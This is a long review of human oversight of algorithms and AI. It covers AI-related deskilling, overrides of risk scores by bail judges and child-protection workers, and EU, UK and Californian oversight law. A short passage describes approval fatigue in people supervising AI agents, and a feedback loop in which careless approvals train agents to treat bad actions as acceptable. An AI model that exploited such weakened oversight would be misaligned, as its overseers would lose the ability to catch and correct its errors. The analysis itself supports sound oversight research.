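*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports possible signs that doctors lost skill after they began working with AI. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

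The 19 doctors were all experienced, which makes the drop more worrying. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. In response to the study, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed to workload. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have found fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. Differences between the patients could also have contributed.

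Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have lost a habit more than an ability. Doctors used to seeing growths highlighted on a screen might search less actively without the highlighting, and could perhaps recover with a little practice. The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how often they caught its mistakes. The two are probably related, since a doctor who searches less thoroughly is more likely to miss what the AI misses.

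Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem is worse with AI agents. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can follow. The overseer has to understand enough of them to approve each important step, but spends most of the day approving steps that are fine. This leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

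They describe experienced software developers who adopt shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Developers who no longer write the code become less familiar with it and struggle to find and fix even simple problems. New workers may be worse off, because they may never learn the skills that their older colleagues are losing.

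Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers use overseers' approvals to train the next version of an agent, careless approvals could teach it that bad actions are acceptable. The resulting errors would reach overseers who are even less able to recognise them.

The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper and combines several problems that need different remedies. Fatigue can set in within an afternoon and pass after a rest, while a lost skill takes practice to rebuild. Unfamiliarity with particular code is a separate problem, because even a highly skilled developer may not know what an agent wrote that morning. Much of the evidence comes from developers' own accounts or from people using AI for other purposes, such as writing essays. It does not show how an overseer's ability to catch an agent's errors changes over months of supervision.

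The paper recommends that employers train overseers to recognise fatigue, rotate them between roles and preserve their skill in the underlying work. Recruiters, for example, could assess some applicants each week without seeing the software's scores. This would take up some of the time the software was supposed to save, but it would also let the employer regularly test whether its overseers can still do the work themselves.

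## Overrides in courts, welfare agencies and firms

Researchers studying real decisions rarely know which of an algorithm's outputs were wrong, as they would in a laboratory experiment, so they have to work out what would have happened if the judge, social worker or manager had followed the algorithm. Most of the algorithms in these studies are simple risk scores, much cruder than current AI.

### The selective-outcome problem

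A judge may detain a defendant whom an algorithm recommended releasing before trial. The override is a mistake if the defendant would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble. But nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done, so researchers can only see how releases turned out.

It is hard to compare a judge with an algorithm because nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose the algorithm would release 100 defendants, but the judge releases only 80 of them, and eight of the 80 miss a court date or commit a new offence. Releasing all 100 would have led to eight failures if the other 20 had all behaved well and 28 if they had all behaved badly, so the algorithm's failure rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. Assuming that the 20 would have behaved like the 80 is risky, because the judge presumably had some reason to detain them.

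In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large US city. They calculated the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm under the best and worst assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The share ranged from 0% to 98%.

Researchers can get around the problem when courts assign cases to judges at random, because they can then compare strict and lenient judges. They can also use an outcome recorded for everyone, such as hospital visits. Sometimes a software fault gives them a set of outputs known to be wrong.

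### Bail judges who override an algorithm

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges receive a report with two scores from 1 to 6. One predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date, and the other predicts whether police will arrest the defendant again before the case ends. Both come from a points system based on factors such as age, charges and criminal record. The algorithm recommends detaining anyone with the highest rearrest score, about 16% of defendants. Judges can override the algorithm for any reason.

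The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. In these figures, the detained include people who stayed in jail because they did not pay bail.

Judges work in rotating shifts, so chance largely determines whether a defendant gets a strict or a lenient one. Some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest. By extending the trend to a release rate of 100%, they estimated that the misconduct rate would be 14.7% if every defendant were released. They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores to estimate the misconduct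 rate if the city had released only the people the algorithm rated safest.

They could then calculate, for each judge,

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

For example, if the algorithm had released about 84% of defendants, its misconduct rate would have been 13.8%. A judge who released the same share and had a misconduct rate of 17% would have an effect of 3.2 percentage points. Comparing the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate separates skill from leniency, much as signal detection theory separates sensitivity from threshold. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does, but prefers to release more of them, has an effect of zero.

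On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to detain, but this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

Detention prevented some misconduct, even though the misconduct rate among those released would have been lower if the city had released everyone (14.7% compared with 15.9%). Judges released only 83% of defendants, so there were about 13 cases of misconduct for every 100 defendants. Releasing everyone would have raised that to about 15.

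The judges' worse performance doesn't seem to come from aims that the misconduct rate doesn't capture, such as preventing violence in particular. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted offences by their cost to society. The results also don't depend much on how the researchers extended the trend. When they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, and allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour by the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

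### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best ones with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues compared 19 judges who had a reasonable chance of beating the algorithm with 43 who very probably did worse.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a court that tracked only override rates could not have told them apart. They also treated the information the algorithm uses, such as prior arrests, in much the same way. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no significant difference to who was in the better group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

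The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacks. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct especially well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge did predict misconduct.

The weaker judges also seemed to overreact to shocking cases. After hearing the case of a defendant who had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer people over the following four shifts, even though such a case reveals almost nothing about the next defendant. The better judges' release rate barely changed. Across all judges, the misconduct rate did not measurably improve after such a case, so the extra caution seems to have been wasted. The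 contrast between the groups is less certain, because among detentions that went against the algorithm's advice, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

A survey asked 28 of the judges how much weight they gave to different facts when deciding whether to require money bail. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Angelova and colleagues also report that the weaker judges gave more weight to race, but only two of the 17 weaker judges surveyed said they gave it weight, and none of the 11 better judges did.

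### Judges facing an election

Judges facing reelection have a reason to worry about how their decisions look. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined whether this makes them use an algorithm better. The study covered 38,953 bail hearings and 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for reelection in 2017.

Just before the vote, the judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct changed little, and the researchers conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not lead to more effective use of algorithms.

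The timing suggests that the judges' threshold changed, since their ability to assess defendants is unlikely to have improved for a few months and then declined. A change in threshold fits Albright's argument that a recommendation can protect a judge from blame. The lack of a clear effect on misconduct is weaker evidence that following the algorithm didn't help, because the algorithm recommended detention in only 20% of cases. Even a useful change in how judges handled those cases might have had little effect on the overall misconduct rate.

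### Risk scores in sentencing

Sentencing judges can have more legitimate reasons than bail judges to depart from a risk score. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) describe the hope that such scores would standardise decisions and reserve prison for the most dangerous offenders. They later studied how the scores affected felony sentencing in Virginia.

In a 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac report that judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. According to an abstract for a talk by Stevenson, published by Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021), incarceration did not fall overall, even though judges had been told explicitly that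 the scores were meant to reduce it.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, attribute much of this to judges' discretion. Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests they had other objectives. A judge might, for instance, give a young offender with a high risk score a short sentence because a long one seems undeserved. That decision could be defensible even if it led to more crime.

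A sentencing override is therefore harder to call wrong than a bail override. Angelova and colleagues similarly note that their method works only when researchers know what the decision-maker is supposed to achieve and can measure it.

### Call screeners and a faulty risk score

Child protection agencies have to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its hotline workers a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. The score is based on the predicted chance that the agency will place a child outside the home or that someone will report the child again. If the predicted risk of placement is high enough, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who decides not to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

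The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding wrong data into the tool. For example, it sometimes entered zero for a family's past contacts with public services. Most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared how workers responded to correct and incorrect ones. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those the law required the agency to investigate.

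Workers investigated 66% of the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, so they overrode the label about a third of the time, even though they needed approval to do so. They overrode the label more often when it was a mistake, but still investigated 57% of those reports.

Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have had the mandatory label, whatever score they saw.

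Workers did not ignore the tool. After it was introduced, the investigation rate for reports that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at around 45%.

A corrected score is still only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that a decision was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also looked at what happened after the investigations. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15% of the others. This supports the workers' decisions to investigate but does not test their decisions not to, because no investigator visited the families they screened out.

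The workers probably didn't know that the tool was faulty, but they could still reach a sound decision using the call itself and the family's correct records, which they could look up. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well, a concern that research on skill loss makes more pressing.

Judges may also reject some errors more readily than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing recommendations in Maryland that were wrong because of human mistakes. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

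### A randomised trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen half of the families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children.

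Teams could ignore the score, but they looked it up in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The score came with no recommendation, so the nearest equivalent to an override was deciding not to investigate a child with a high score.

Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not the agency investigated their families and so avoid the selective-outcome problem. They combined six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as visits for injuries, into an index of harm.

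Children whose teams could see the score scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on a later index of harm (p = 0.046). They also had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a borderline significant result (p = 0.07). All six components of the index showed less harm, but none was significant at the 5% level on its own. The evidence for a benefit is reasonable but not overwhelming.

The teams achieved this by changing which children they investigated, not by following the score. They investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and access to the score did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children. Among children with the maximum score of 20 whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and only 0.1 above average with it (p = 0.07). Seeing the score seems to have helped teams recognise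 which high-scoring children were safe to leave alone.

With the score available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their meeting notes. They were also more likely, by about the same amount, to use words such as "new" and "prior", which relate the current report to the family's past. The benefits were concentrated in cases where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. The score may have helped by saving workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more time to think about what had changed.

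### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The Colorado trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

Grimon and Mills made an assumption that favours the algorithm: children whom only the workers chose to investigate would have been no worse off without an investigation. For children whom only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits. Even so, teams that could see the score did about as well as the algorithm would have done alone.

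The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that people working with the algorithm would outperform automation, but the estimated difference in child harm was not statistically significant. The evidence on who would have been investigated is better. Under the algorithm alone, significantly more Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated than when workers decided without it, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for them.

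### Evidence from medicine and business

Research on medical overrides is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave AI predictions to professional radiologists. On average, the predictions made the radiologists' decisions more accurate only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. Grimon and Mills cite the study as an example of people overriding algorithms when they shouldn't. The radiologists were reviewing past cases, so no patient's treatment depended on their decisions.

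Angelova and colleagues also cite two studies of doctors departing from written medical guidelines, which raise the same question without involving AI. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) studied patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and found that measurable differences in how much patients benefit did not justify most departures. However, Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medication. This might be because they know when a guideline doesn't fit. If so, some departures that look like mistakes in the data may be justified.

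Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers with high override rates made worse hires. This suggests that the managers were often replacing good recommendations with weaker judgments of their own. But the selective-outcome problem applies here too, because comparing hires leaves out the rejected applicants.

*Generative AI in Action* describes an experiment in which Alibaba randomly gave some customer service workers an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and drafted messages. Workers did not have to use the drafts. On average, those with the assistant worked faster and received better ratings, but their customers were about as likely as other workers' customers to come back with the same problem within three days.

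The weakest workers benefited most. Among the top fifth of workers, customer ratings fell and more customers returned with the same problem, even though these workers were free to ignore the AI's drafts. The researchers suggest that the assistant disrupted how they worked, because they spent longer away from each chat while handling others and took longer to reply. The drafts may have been no worse than what these workers would have written.

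Ratings could also mislead workers about when to rely on the assistant. A worker whose ratings rise may conclude that the assistant's solutions are good, although on average it did not make workers more likely to solve the customer's problem.

### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

The bail study seems to show that discretion does harm and the Colorado trial that it helps, partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who could see the algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone, while the main result in Colorado compares social workers who could see a score with social workers who could not. Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm, but judges may still have made better decisions with its advice than they would have made without it.

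The decisions themselves also differed.

| | Bail judges | Allegheny County hotline workers | Colorado teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information the algorithm did not use | Details of the charge, housing, notes from a pretrial officer | The current call, and the correct records when the tool had wrong ones | The current allegation |
| How they decided | One judge, usually working from a written report before a hearing of under five minutes | One worker, with a supervisor's approval needed to override a mandatory label | About five people, who spent at least 15 minutes on roughly a quarter of reports |
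| Main finding | About 90% did worse than the algorithm alone | Workers overrode wrong labels more often than labels in general | Less harm than without the score, and about as little as under a favourable estimate for the algorithm alone |

Having information that the algorithm lacks seems to matter most, but it isn't enough. The bail judges had such information too, and most of them used it badly. A missing telephone number, for example, is a much weaker clue than a caller's account of what happened to a child last night. Colorado's workers also knew what their tool left out. Their training included examples such as a child who had never been in contact with the agency, and so would probably get a low score, but whose report clearly alleged sexual abuse. When the trial ended, supervisors still remembered that the score summarised only the family's history.

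Researchers disagree about what to do with this extra information. Grimon and Mills suggest that keeping some of it out of the algorithm can help, so that workers have something of their own to contribute. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the information that the best judges use. The first approach may keep workers engaged, but it could also leave the algorithm less accurate than it could be. That approach will become harder to justify as AI gets better at using calls and written notes, which the Colorado tool could not read.

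Workload could explain some of the difference between settings. A bail judge with a few minutes per case has little time to find out whether an odd detail matters, while a team can discuss it. But neither study varied the time available, and more time might not help a judge who focuses on the wrong facts. Teams may also make better decisions because several people are involved. In Colorado, the estimated benefit of the score was somewhat greater in larger teams, but the difference was too uncertain to draw a conclusion.

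Bail judges also get poor feedback. They never learn how a detained defendant would have behaved, and if a released defendant is charged again, the case usually goes to a different judge. A judge could therefore make the same mistake for years. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which released defendants later missed court or were arrested again. That could help, but a judge who hears only about bad releases may simply become stricter. Feedback should also include released defendants who seemed risky but caused no trouble.

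Incentives can change how often people override without making them better at choosing when to do so. This appears to have happened to judges before an election, and to the freelancers in Almog's experiment when an evaluator could see how much they relied on AI. Allegheny County's approval rule made overriding harder, but workers still did it in about a third of the cases the rule covered. The rule may have discouraged useful overrides as well as harmful ones, but the study cannot show which kind it discouraged.

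### Workers' attitudes in field studies

These studies provide little direct evidence about attitudes to AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not measure workers' attitudes, and they warn against treating a decision to follow a score as a sign of trust. A hotline worker may believe that a family's history is as worrying as the score suggests but still decide that today's call doesn't justify an investigation.

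Angelova and colleagues asked judges which facts matter to them, but not what they think of the algorithm. A judge who rejects its advice might distrust it, feel more confident in their own judgment, or have noticed something in the file. In Colorado, most of what is known about workers' views of the tool comes from informal conversations. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges had other objectives, but they infer this from the sentences the judges gave.

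The laboratory finding that sceptics override more often could therefore also hold for judges and social workers, but these field studies can't confirm it. An agency could test it by asking staff about their attitudes before introducing a tool, assigning cases at random, and comparing the results of their decisions. It would still need a recorded outcome for every case, including those where the worker decided to do nothing.

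## What the law requires of human overseers

Some of the rules in the field studies made it harder to override an algorithm. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason, and Allegheny County's hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval. Newer laws instead require organisations to put someone in a position to override an AI system, or give extra rights to people affected by a decision in which no human was really involved.

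These laws bind the company that makes the system (the provider) or the organisation that uses it (in the EU AI Act, the deployer), not the overseer personally. Under other laws, a worker who misses an error may face discipline or, for a radiologist, a malpractice claim. None of the rules below sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or limits how often they may wrongly override the system.

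| Rule | Who owes the duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Since 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (design for oversight) | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (people who oversee) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates as Article 14 |
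| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that decide why and how to process personal data | Since 25 May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same kind of organisation, under UK law | Since 5 February 2026 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms | Through national laws, due by 2 December 2026 |
| California's SB 947 | Employers | From 1 July 2027 |

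### The AI Act's moving dates

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Article 4 covers every AI system, while Articles 14 and 26 cover only "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, scoring creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. The second is AI used in regulated products, such as medical devices, that fall under the product safety laws listed in Annex I.

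Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

In December 2026, an EU employer that uses scoring software must take some action on its recruiters' AI literacy, but the AI Act does not yet require the employer to give them the authority to override a score.

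Some employers will have much longer, because the Act will not cover a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that this exemption protects a whole type and model, not only the copies already sold. An employer could apparently buy scoring software in 2029 and owe no duties under Article 26, if the provider first sold the same version before December 2027. Providers update software often, so a lot will depend on what counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

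The Omnibus also stopped both articles from applying directly to AI in machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must carry over include Article 14 but not Article 26. An employer may therefore have an industrial robot designed for human oversight but no specific duty to assign a competent person to oversee it, though general workplace safety law still applies.

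### Systems that people can understand and stop

Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the overseer must be able to:

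- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

These abilities overlap with the conditions for catching an error. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, the provider could explain that accents and poor microphones make transcripts less accurate, display a warning when the sound is bad, and let the manager change the score. The Act requires such measures only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system may need fewer than one that diagnoses cancer.

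Article 14 is unusual in naming a psychological bias, automation bias, particularly in systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. It does not mention the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. A provider only has to enable overseers to *remain aware* of automation bias, not show that they resist it. The article does not specify whether a paragraph in the manual is enough or whether the screen must display repeated reminders.

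Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this duty falls unevenly on providers and deployers, a criticism relevant to whether such laws can work.

Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify it. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate.

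### People with competence, authority and support

Deployers choose who oversees a system that a provider has designed. *Article 26*, published by the European Commission, requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, describes the same division of work, in which providers supply the basic tools for oversight and deployers find suitable people to use them.

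The division matters because an override button does not give anyone authority. If a recruiter can change a score on the screen but needs three signatures before inviting the candidate, the provider may have met its duty while the employer has not. Similarly, the provider can document the software's weak points, but the employer has to make sure the recruiter's training covers them.

Article 26 does not define competence, training, authority or support, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. "Support" could plausibly include enough time, access to the underlying files, and a technical expert. An employer that allowed 15 seconds per file would have trouble arguing that this was enough time, but the article sets no minimum.

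Official guidance on the details is still incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) say that separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers are still to come. Such guidelines do not bind the courts. Providers that follow an official "harmonised standard" will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. However, the only such standard published for high-risk systems concerns quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guideline on Article 14.

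Deployers have other duties that could produce evidence about oversight. They must monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. The logs may record overrides, but they won't show which outputs were wrong.

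Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must also inform those people, so a job applicant should learn that software scored the application. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

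### A weaker duty to teach AI literacy

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and added that organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers thought the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened small firms.

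Employers still have to consider what their staff already know, the context in which they use the AI, and the people they use it on. A recruiter who uses AI to reject applicants should therefore probably get a different course from a designer who uses it to make pictures for a newsletter. But employers do not have to test whether a course made staff better at catching errors, and the research on training gives little reason to assume that a general lesson would. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

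### Human involvement under the GDPR

Adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk under the AI Act, because the reviewer does not change what the system is for. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines make this explicit. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, however, adding a reviewer can take a decision out of Article 22, which gives organisations a reason to claim that a human was involved.

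Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

Organisations can still make such decisions in three situations: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

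A human can therefore enter the process before or after the decision. A recruiter who assesses an application before rejecting it may keep the decision outside Article 22. If the software rejects the applicant automatically under one of the article's exceptions, a human may have to reconsider the case. Unlike most overseers, this reviewer has a complaint to suggest that something may be wrong.

*CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the word "solely" in the article as a long-standing concern. If one click by an employee made a decision only partly automated, organisations could avoid the article with almost no effort.

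### Why a token approval does not count

The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating" human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The authorities expect oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. They also tell organisations to record how far humans are involved and at what stage, as part of assessing the risks to people's data.

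In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a different approach in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders and other businesses. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the company for the data it held on her. It told her her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors it used or their weights, saying these were trade secrets. It also argued that the businesses receiving its scores made the decisions.

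The German court hearing the case worried that this argument would leave a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made a decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument. According to the National Law Review, calculating the score is itself automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and interprets the ruling as covering decisions in which bank employees took part.

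That reading seems right, but the ruling does not establish how much work a bank employee would have to do for the involvement to count. The court treated the calculation of the score, which no human had reviewed, as the decision. It did not compare careful lending officers with careless ones. The case does show that a human step at the end of a process does not necessarily protect an organisation if a score has in practice already settled the outcome.

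A similar argument could apply to hiring. If employers almost always reject applicants with low scores, calculating the scores might count as the decision. Responsibility may then depend on whether the software company produces scores for its own purposes, as SCHUFA does, or only processes data on the employer's instructions.

Reviewers who almost always agree with a system may still be checking its outputs properly, because the system may nearly always be right. The ICO allows for this in its guidance on AI, warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system *and* cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. An employer whose reviewers rarely override the system would therefore want some record of what they looked at.

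### The UK's "meaningful human involvement" test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The government can make regulations that specify what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

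Under ICO guidance, reviewers should take an active part, weigh up and interpret the AI's recommendation, consider all the available information, and have the competence and authority to go against it. The recruiting manager who only glances at the red candidates fails this test despite having the training and access to do better, because reviewers should also use their competence and authority.

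The test applies to each decision separately. In the example, the manager might be meaningfully involved in choosing among the green candidates, whose answers they read, but not in rejecting the red ones.

In most cases, failing the test no longer makes a decision unlawful. The Act allows solely automated decisions more widely than the EU does, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation that makes a significant decision this way must tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The employer in the ICO's example could therefore comply either by having the manager read the rejected candidates' answers or by treating the rejections as automated and offering these safeguards.

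### Protection for the people who oversee platforms

The AI Act leaves the EU and its member states free to give workers stronger protection (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the law). The Platform Work Directive does this for people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the national laws that put the directive into effect.

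Platforms must have enough staff to oversee decisions that automated systems make or support. At least every two years, they must also evaluate how those decisions affect people, with workers' representatives involved. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, they must take steps to prevent it, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. This resembles the higher level of oversight in Gaube and colleagues' framework.

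Overseers must have competence, training and the authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job. None of the other laws described here protects overseers as directly. This protection would help an overseer who fears that disagreeing with the software will annoy management, but not one who expects to become redundant because the software is improving.

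Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or make any equally harmful decision. Workers can ask for an explanation of automated decisions and request a review of the most serious ones. The platform must reply to a review request within two weeks.

### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2027. When the legislature passed it, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described it as the first law of its kind in the United States (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) includes the enacted text, but the site's summary mentions a requirement for workers' consent that is not in the law.

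An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

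Suppose warehouse software recommends dismissing a worker for scanning too few parcels. The law allows a manager to check the recommendation either against the scanning records or by asking the worker's supervisor. If a broken scanner had failed to record half the parcels, only asking the supervisor would be likely to reveal it.

This law is more specific than the AI Act about what a reviewer has to do but, unlike the AI Act, does not require the reviewer to have any particular competence or training. It bans retaliation against employees who use their rights under the law or help to enforce it, which would cover a reviewer who reports a violation. It does not specifically protect a reviewer who simply refuses to confirm the software's recommendation.

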